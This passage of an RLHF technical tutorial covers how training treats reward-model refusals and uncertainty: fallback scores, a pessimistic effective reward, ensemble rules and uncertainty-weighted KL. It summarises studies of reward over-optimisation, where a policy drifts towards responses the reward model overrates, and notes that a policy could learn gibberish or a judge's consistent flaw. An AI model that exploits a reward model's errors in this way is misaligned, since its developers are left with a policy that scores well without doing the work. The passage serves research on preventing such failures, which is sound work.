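The advantages in the middle column are all 1.125 times those on the right. In general, if m is the mean of the K − 1 scored responses, dropping gives each of them an advantage of (rᵢ − m)(K − 1)/(K − 2), and substituting m gives (rᵢ − m)K/(K − 1). The refused response contributes nothing to the update either way. Dropping a response therefore acts like giving it the mean of the others, up to a constant factor. (Algorithms that also divide by the group's standard deviation have a different factor.)

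Dropping a response implicitly gives it the average score of the policy's scored responses, which rises as the policy improves. Once that average reaches 10, a dropped response counts as a 10. If the policy sometimes writes gibberish that the reward model never scores, only the KL penalty discourages the gibberish.

A preference predictor refuses pairs instead of single responses. The advantage above is also the average reward gap between a response and each of the others, so the program can treat a refused pair as a tie by setting its gap to zero. Take the earlier responses A, B and A+, where A+ improves on A and neither can be ranked against B. Zero gaps can tie B with both while keeping A+ ahead of A, which a single score for each response cannot do. Suppose the predictor puts A+ ahead of A by 0.5 and refuses the other two pairs, and that each update changes a response's probability in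 proportion to that probability times its average advantage. B's advantage is always zero, and A+ gains exactly what A loses. If each response starts at one third, A+ ends at two thirds and B stays at one third. A neural network would only approximate this, since an update to one response also changes the probabilities of similar ones.

### A fixed fallback value

The program can also replace ⊥ with a constant c. Under the KL-penalised objective, the optimal policy then multiplies the reference probability of each response that received ⊥ by exp(c/β) before normalising. Suppose 90% of the reference policy's responses score 0, 5% score 1, and the reward model returns ⊥ for the remaining 5%. With β = 0.5, the optimal policy depends on c as follows.

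| Value of a refused response | Refused share of the policy's responses |
|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5% |
| 0 | 3.8% |
| Mean of the scored responses (as when dropping) | 6.6% |
| 1 | 22.5% |
| 2 | 68% |

Work on language models that themselves abstain also adjusts the reward for abstaining. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) gives the policy a fixed reward for ending its answer with ⊥, and uses the size of that reward to control the abstention rate. *TIAR* (2026) analyses a scheme with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. An attempt with probability p of being correct has an expected reward of 2p − 1, so the policy does better to abstain when p is below one half. *TIAR* proposes a reward for abstaining that falls from 1 to −1 as p rises from 0 to 1.

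The analogy with reward models is limited. Developers want a language model to abstain when its answer would probably be wrong. But a reward model can abstain from scoring a response that is good, bad or merely unusual, and developers usually have no reason to want more such responses.

A constant fallback score is also hard to choose when the reward model was trained on comparisons, because comparisons don't determine the zero point for each prompt. A fallback of 0 could be above every score for one prompt and below every score for another. One remedy is to first subtract the reference policy's average score on the same prompt from each score. A fallback of 0 then gives an unscored response the same reward as an average reference response, which is roughly neutral at the start of training and becomes a penalty as the policy improves.

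### The pessimistic effective reward

Instead of returning ⊥, an uncertain reward model may give several possible scores for a response. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tests three ways of turning an ensemble's scores into one reward: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives all three from one formula.

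Let p be the distribution of possible rewards for a response. An adversary may replace p with any distribution Q to lower the expected reward, but pays β times the KL divergence of Q from p. The effective reward r̃ is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

r̃ = min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) }.

To find it, let C = E_p[exp(−r/β)] and Q*(r) = p(r) exp(−r/β)/C, which shifts probability towards low rewards. Expanding KL(Q ‖ Q*) and rearranging gives

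E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) = β · KL(Q ‖ Q*) − β log C.

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero when Q = Q*. The minimum is therefore

r̃ = −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)].

When β is very large, any change to p costs too much, so r̃ approaches the mean. When β is close to zero, the adversary can put all the probability on the lowest score. With K equally weighted members, r̃ is at most β ln K above the minimum, so it approaches the minimum as β shrinks. Between these limits, the formula expands to

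r̃ = μ − σ²/(2β) + κ₃/(6β²) − …,

where μ is the mean, σ² the variance and κ₃ the third central moment, which is zero for symmetric distributions. If p is normal, every term after the second is zero, which leaves a variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β). For other distributions, the variance penalty truncates the series.

The factor exp(r̃/β) in the optimal policy equals 1/E_p[exp(−r/β)], the harmonic mean of the factors that the individual members' scores would give. Using the mean score instead gives the geometric mean of those factors, which is higher whenever the members disagree.

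Suppose that eight members of an ensemble score a response 2 and two score it −2. The mean is 1.2 and the sample variance is 2.84. At β = 1, the exact value is

−ln(0.8e⁻² + 0.2e²) = −ln 1.586 = −0.46,

and the Gaussian rule (the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β)) gives 1.2 − 2.84/2 = −0.22.

| β | Exact effective reward | Gaussian rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.22 |
| 0.25 | −1.60 | −4.49 |

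At β = 0.25, the Gaussian rule gives a value below every member's score because it assumes a lower tail that the ensemble's scores do not have. The optimal policy then cuts the odds of this response, relative to one that all members score 0, by a factor of about 60 million. Under the exact formula, it cuts them by a factor of about 600. If the eight members were right, the policy should instead have raised those odds by a factor of about 3,000.

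Hahami and colleagues still recommend the Gaussian rule for small ensembles, because with five members even the variance has a relative error of about 71%, and higher terms are harder to estimate. But the rule's λ becomes very large at the small values of β common in RLHF. At β = 0.02, λ is 25, so a standard deviation of only 0.5 lowers a response's score by 6.25 points. Coste and colleagues used λ = 0.1 in one reinforcement learning experiment and found a KL coefficient of 0.01 effective. For that coefficient, the rule gives λ = 50. Hahami and colleagues note that the adversary's β need not equal the policy's, and that a tuned λ may be compensating for badly calibrated variances. Their paper has no training experiments, so it doesn't show which value works better.

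The case for pessimism depends on optimisation, which tends to favour responses that the reward model overrates. Uncertainty alone does not justify pessimism, because the usual objective is linear in the reward, so averaging it over uncertain rewards amounts to using the mean score. Hahami and colleagues derive an optimistic counterpart, β log E_p[exp(r/β)], from a Bayesian argument in which uncertainty raises the effective reward.

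### When maximum likelihood fails and pessimism succeeds

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that a pessimistic method can succeed where ordinary maximum likelihood training fails. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model. Maximum likelihood picks the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. The pessimistic method keeps a set of plausible weights around that fit, and the set is wide in directions that the comparisons rarely tested. It then picks the policy with the highest average reward under the worst weights in the set.

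They prove that, in one problem with four responses, the policy that maximises the fitted reward loses at least 0.1 on average compared with the best response, for every number of comparisons n > 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the pessimistic policy loses at most C · log(1/δ)/√n, where C is a constant.

The proof uses these responses, whose true reward is −1 times the first feature plus 0.1 times the second.

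| Response | First feature | Second feature | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.9 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

Annotators compare responses 1 and 2 n − 1 times and responses 2 and 3 once. Response 3 is better than response 2, but under the Bradley–Terry model the annotator picks response 2 about 27% of the time. When that happens, the fit gives the first feature a positive weight, so the policy picks response 1 or 2 and loses at least 1. The average loss is therefore at least 0.27, however many times annotators compare responses 1 and 2.

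The pessimistic method discounts responses 1 and 2, because a single comparison reveals little about the first feature's weight. The other comparisons measure the second feature's weight accurately, and with enough of them the method picks response 4 over response 3, even though nobody compared response 4 with anything.

The general guarantee depends on data coverage. When the comparisons vary every feature, the pessimistic policy's loss is at most

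C · √((d + log(1/δ))/n) · ‖Σ^(−1/2)(φ* − v)‖.

Here d is the number of features, φ* is the average feature vector of the best policy's responses, and v is a fixed reference vector, such as the features of a common response. The matrix Σ is the average of zzᵀ over the comparisons, where z is the difference between the two responses' feature vectors. The constant C now also depends on the permitted range of rewards and can grow exponentially with it.

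The coverage condition requires the last factor to stay bounded. Comparisons must test the features that distinguish the best policy's responses from v, but they need not test those of bad responses. In the example, with v = 0, the factor is √(n/(n − 1)), which is close to 1 when n is large. If the data do not cover the best policy, the bound still holds with any other policy in its place. The pessimistic method therefore does nearly as well as the best policy that the data cover well, but it may miss a better policy that the data do not cover well.

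Maximum likelihood fails here in a worst case, where annotators test one direction only once, however many comparisons they make. If a fixed share of comparisons were between response 2 and response 3, maximum likelihood would eventually learn the right weights. Pessimism also does badly in some cases, such as the help desk with one exceptional question. For nonlinear rewards, Zhu and colleagues give only a bound with a term that more data does not remove, and their algorithm may not be directly usable with neural networks. They suggest that the KL penalty serves as a practical form of pessimism.

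### Ensembles against over-optimisation

In 2023, Coste and colleagues followed the gold-model design of Gao, Schulman and Hilton, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model and pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. They flipped 25% of the labels in one version of the data to imitate human disagreement. They trained ensembles of five proxy reward models that differed only in random seed, most with 44 million parameters, and optimised a 1.4-billion-parameter policy against each rule.

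In best-of-N selection with up to 12,500 candidates, ensembles raised the final gold score over the average single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the gold score eventually declined for ensembles that used the mean of their members' scores, because one member's large error can still raise the average. It did not decline for ensembles that used the minimum score or a variance penalty.

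Over-optimisation was harder to control in reinforcement learning with PPO, a standard algorithm for RLHF. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced over-optimisation but did not stop it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 stopped it without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which made the policy perform significantly worse. With noisy labels, disagreement within the ensemble grew by about 150% during training on the mean, but by only about 20% with the variance penalty. Training on the mean had evidently moved the policy towards responses on which the reward models disagreed, while the variance penalty mostly kept it away from them.

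Later work has reduced the computing resources such ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that one network with three output heads reached a gold score similar to that of three separate reward models. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) uses the minimum and the variance penalty as its two ensemble rules. None of these rules helps when all the members overrate the same response, as in the drift Eisenstein and colleagues observed.

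### Staying close to the reference where scores are uncertain

Another approach leaves the score alone and makes it more expensive to act on an uncertain one. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, multiply the KL term for each response by the variance σ² of its reward, so the policy maximises the average of

r(x, y) − βσ²(x, y) · ln(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)).

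They give the optimal policy as proportional to π_ref · exp(r/(βσ²)). Setting the derivative to zero gives a slightly different answer,

π = π_ref · exp((r − m)/(βσ²) − 1),

where m is the number that makes the probabilities for a prompt sum to one. It does not cancel, because each response divides it by a different variance. As σ² grows, the exponent approaches −1 and the response keeps about 37% of its reference probability, whether its score is high or low. A variance penalty on the score would instead drive its probability towards zero. The weighted KL term is therefore gentler on unusual responses that turn out to be good, though it cannot promote them either.

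Banerjee and colleagues trained 80 policies with the weighted term and 80 with an ordinary one for each of seven combinations of language model and reward source. In one combination, the language model was GPT-2, ten small reward models supplied the mean and variance, and a larger reward model's scores were treated as the true reward. There, 5% of the policies trained with the weighted term did worse than the reference policy, compared with 29% of those trained with the ordinary term. The average true reward was 0.34 with the weighted term and 0.31 without it, a difference well within the noise.

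In the other six combinations, a prompted language model gave each response an interval of scores. The training reward was a random number from the interval, and the true reward was its midpoint. The weighted term reduced the risk of falling below the reference in all six, from 36% to 7% in the best case but only from 29% to 24% in two others. These conditions were more favourable than those with real reward models, because the noise was artificial and its exact variance was known. The weighting can also strengthen the penalty overall. If a response has an interval 20 points wide, the variance is 33, so the KL term for that response counts 33 times as much as in the paper's ordinary objective. Some of the added reliability may have come from staying closer to the reference policy.

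### Sending uncertain pairs to a judge

A stronger judge can supply the missing comparison. Xu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter preference predictor on 6,766 human comparisons. For each pair, it outputs a reward gap and an uncertainty that grows with the pair's distance from the training data. When the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, the training program sends the pair to DeepSeek-R1, a large language model that reasons at length before judging. Xu and colleagues ignore uncertainty that comes from a close comparison, because a better judge cannot settle a question on which people are split.

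To test whether the uncertainty estimates helped, they compared this router with one that sent the same number of pairs to the judge at random. The table shows accuracy on two benchmarks of preference pairs.

| Benchmark and share sent to the judge | Predictor alone | Random pairs | Uncertain pairs | Judge on all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, 9.2% | 87.3% | 87.5% | 89.2% | 92.3% |
| RewardBench, 42.5% | 87.3% | 89.1% | 91.6% | 92.3% |
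| RM-Bench, 10.7% | 68.0% | 70.0% | 71.6% | 88.1% |
| RM-Bench, 44.1% | 68.0% | 77.1% | 81.9% | 88.1% |

The judge takes longer on uncertain pairs, so the uncertainty router needs more time than the random one for the same number of calls. On RM-Bench, sending 26.7% of pairs to the judge took 2,200 seconds with the uncertainty router and 1,979 with the random one. The uncertainty router was 3.1 points more accurate at that number of calls. Interpolating between the random router's results suggests that the uncertainty router would lead by about 2 points if both took the same time.

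The gains were smaller when Xu and colleagues used the routers to train policies. The policy wrote four responses to each of about 20,000 prompts, and the program computed advantages from the six pairwise gaps between them. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the win rate was 28.1% without a judge. It rose to 29.8% when the judge decided the most uncertain 18% of pairs, and to 28.5% when the judge decided a similar number chosen at random. When the judge decided only 6% of pairs, also chosen at random, the win rate fell to 26.5%. Better labels should not make a policy worse, so differences of a point or two may be mostly noise.

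The judge makes mistakes too. It was wrong on 23% of the chat comparisons in RM-Bench and on 14% of the difficult chat comparisons in RewardBench. On RewardBench's easier chat comparisons, it was slightly less accurate than the predictor it was meant to correct (95.5% against 95.8%).

Converting verdicts to rewards can magnify these mistakes. The program turns a verdict for one response into a preference probability of 1 − ε, with ε small, and then into a reward gap. If ε were 0.01, the gap would be ln 99, or about 4.6, whether the choice was easy or hard for the judge. A pair to which the predictor assigns a 75% preference has a gap of only 1.1. A wrong verdict on an uncertain pair could therefore move the policy several times as far as a correct prediction on an ordinary one. If the judge consistently favours some flaw, the policy will learn to produce it. The threshold guarantees for judges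 do not rule this out, since they assume that the pairs keep coming from the same distribution.

### Asking people, and making refusals rarer

A person can settle some cases that a judge cannot, but training produces many of them. In the experiment with four responses per prompt, the judge decided 21,363 pairs in the run that used it most. At one minute per pair, a person would need about 356 hours, and training would have to pause for the answers or continue without them. Xu and colleagues suggest sending only the most uncertain pairs to annotators and adding the new labels to the reward model's data. In their experiment, the program used each verdict for one policy update and did not retrain the predictor, so the predictor stayed just as uncertain about the next similar pair.

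Without new labels, pessimism can keep a good response out of use permanently. Suppose an unfamiliar response has a true reward 1 higher than the policy's usual one, so annotators would prefer it 73% of the time. After k direct comparisons, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 2.26/√k. A rule that subtracts two standard errors favours the new response only after about 21 comparisons, even if the estimate is exactly right. If the policy writes this response once in 10,000 attempts and annotators label random samples, they would need to label about 210,000 samples to see it 21 times. Pessimism makes the response even rarer, which increases the number of samples needed.

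Annotators can avoid the wait by choosing the pairs with the most uncertain scores. Zhu and colleagues point out that a learner can also use their analysis to request the comparisons whose feature differences were least covered by earlier ones. The same uncertainty then lowers a response's reward in policy training and raises its priority for labelling. A developer who wants both pessimistic training and labels for uncertain responses has to sample some responses from another source, such as the reference policy or a separate policy that seeks out uncertainty.

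The refusal rate on a fixed set of responses should then fall as the reward model learns from the labels. If it does not, the new comparisons may be testing the wrong features, or annotators may be unable to rank the responses. In the second case, the developer has to record "cannot be ranked" as an answer.
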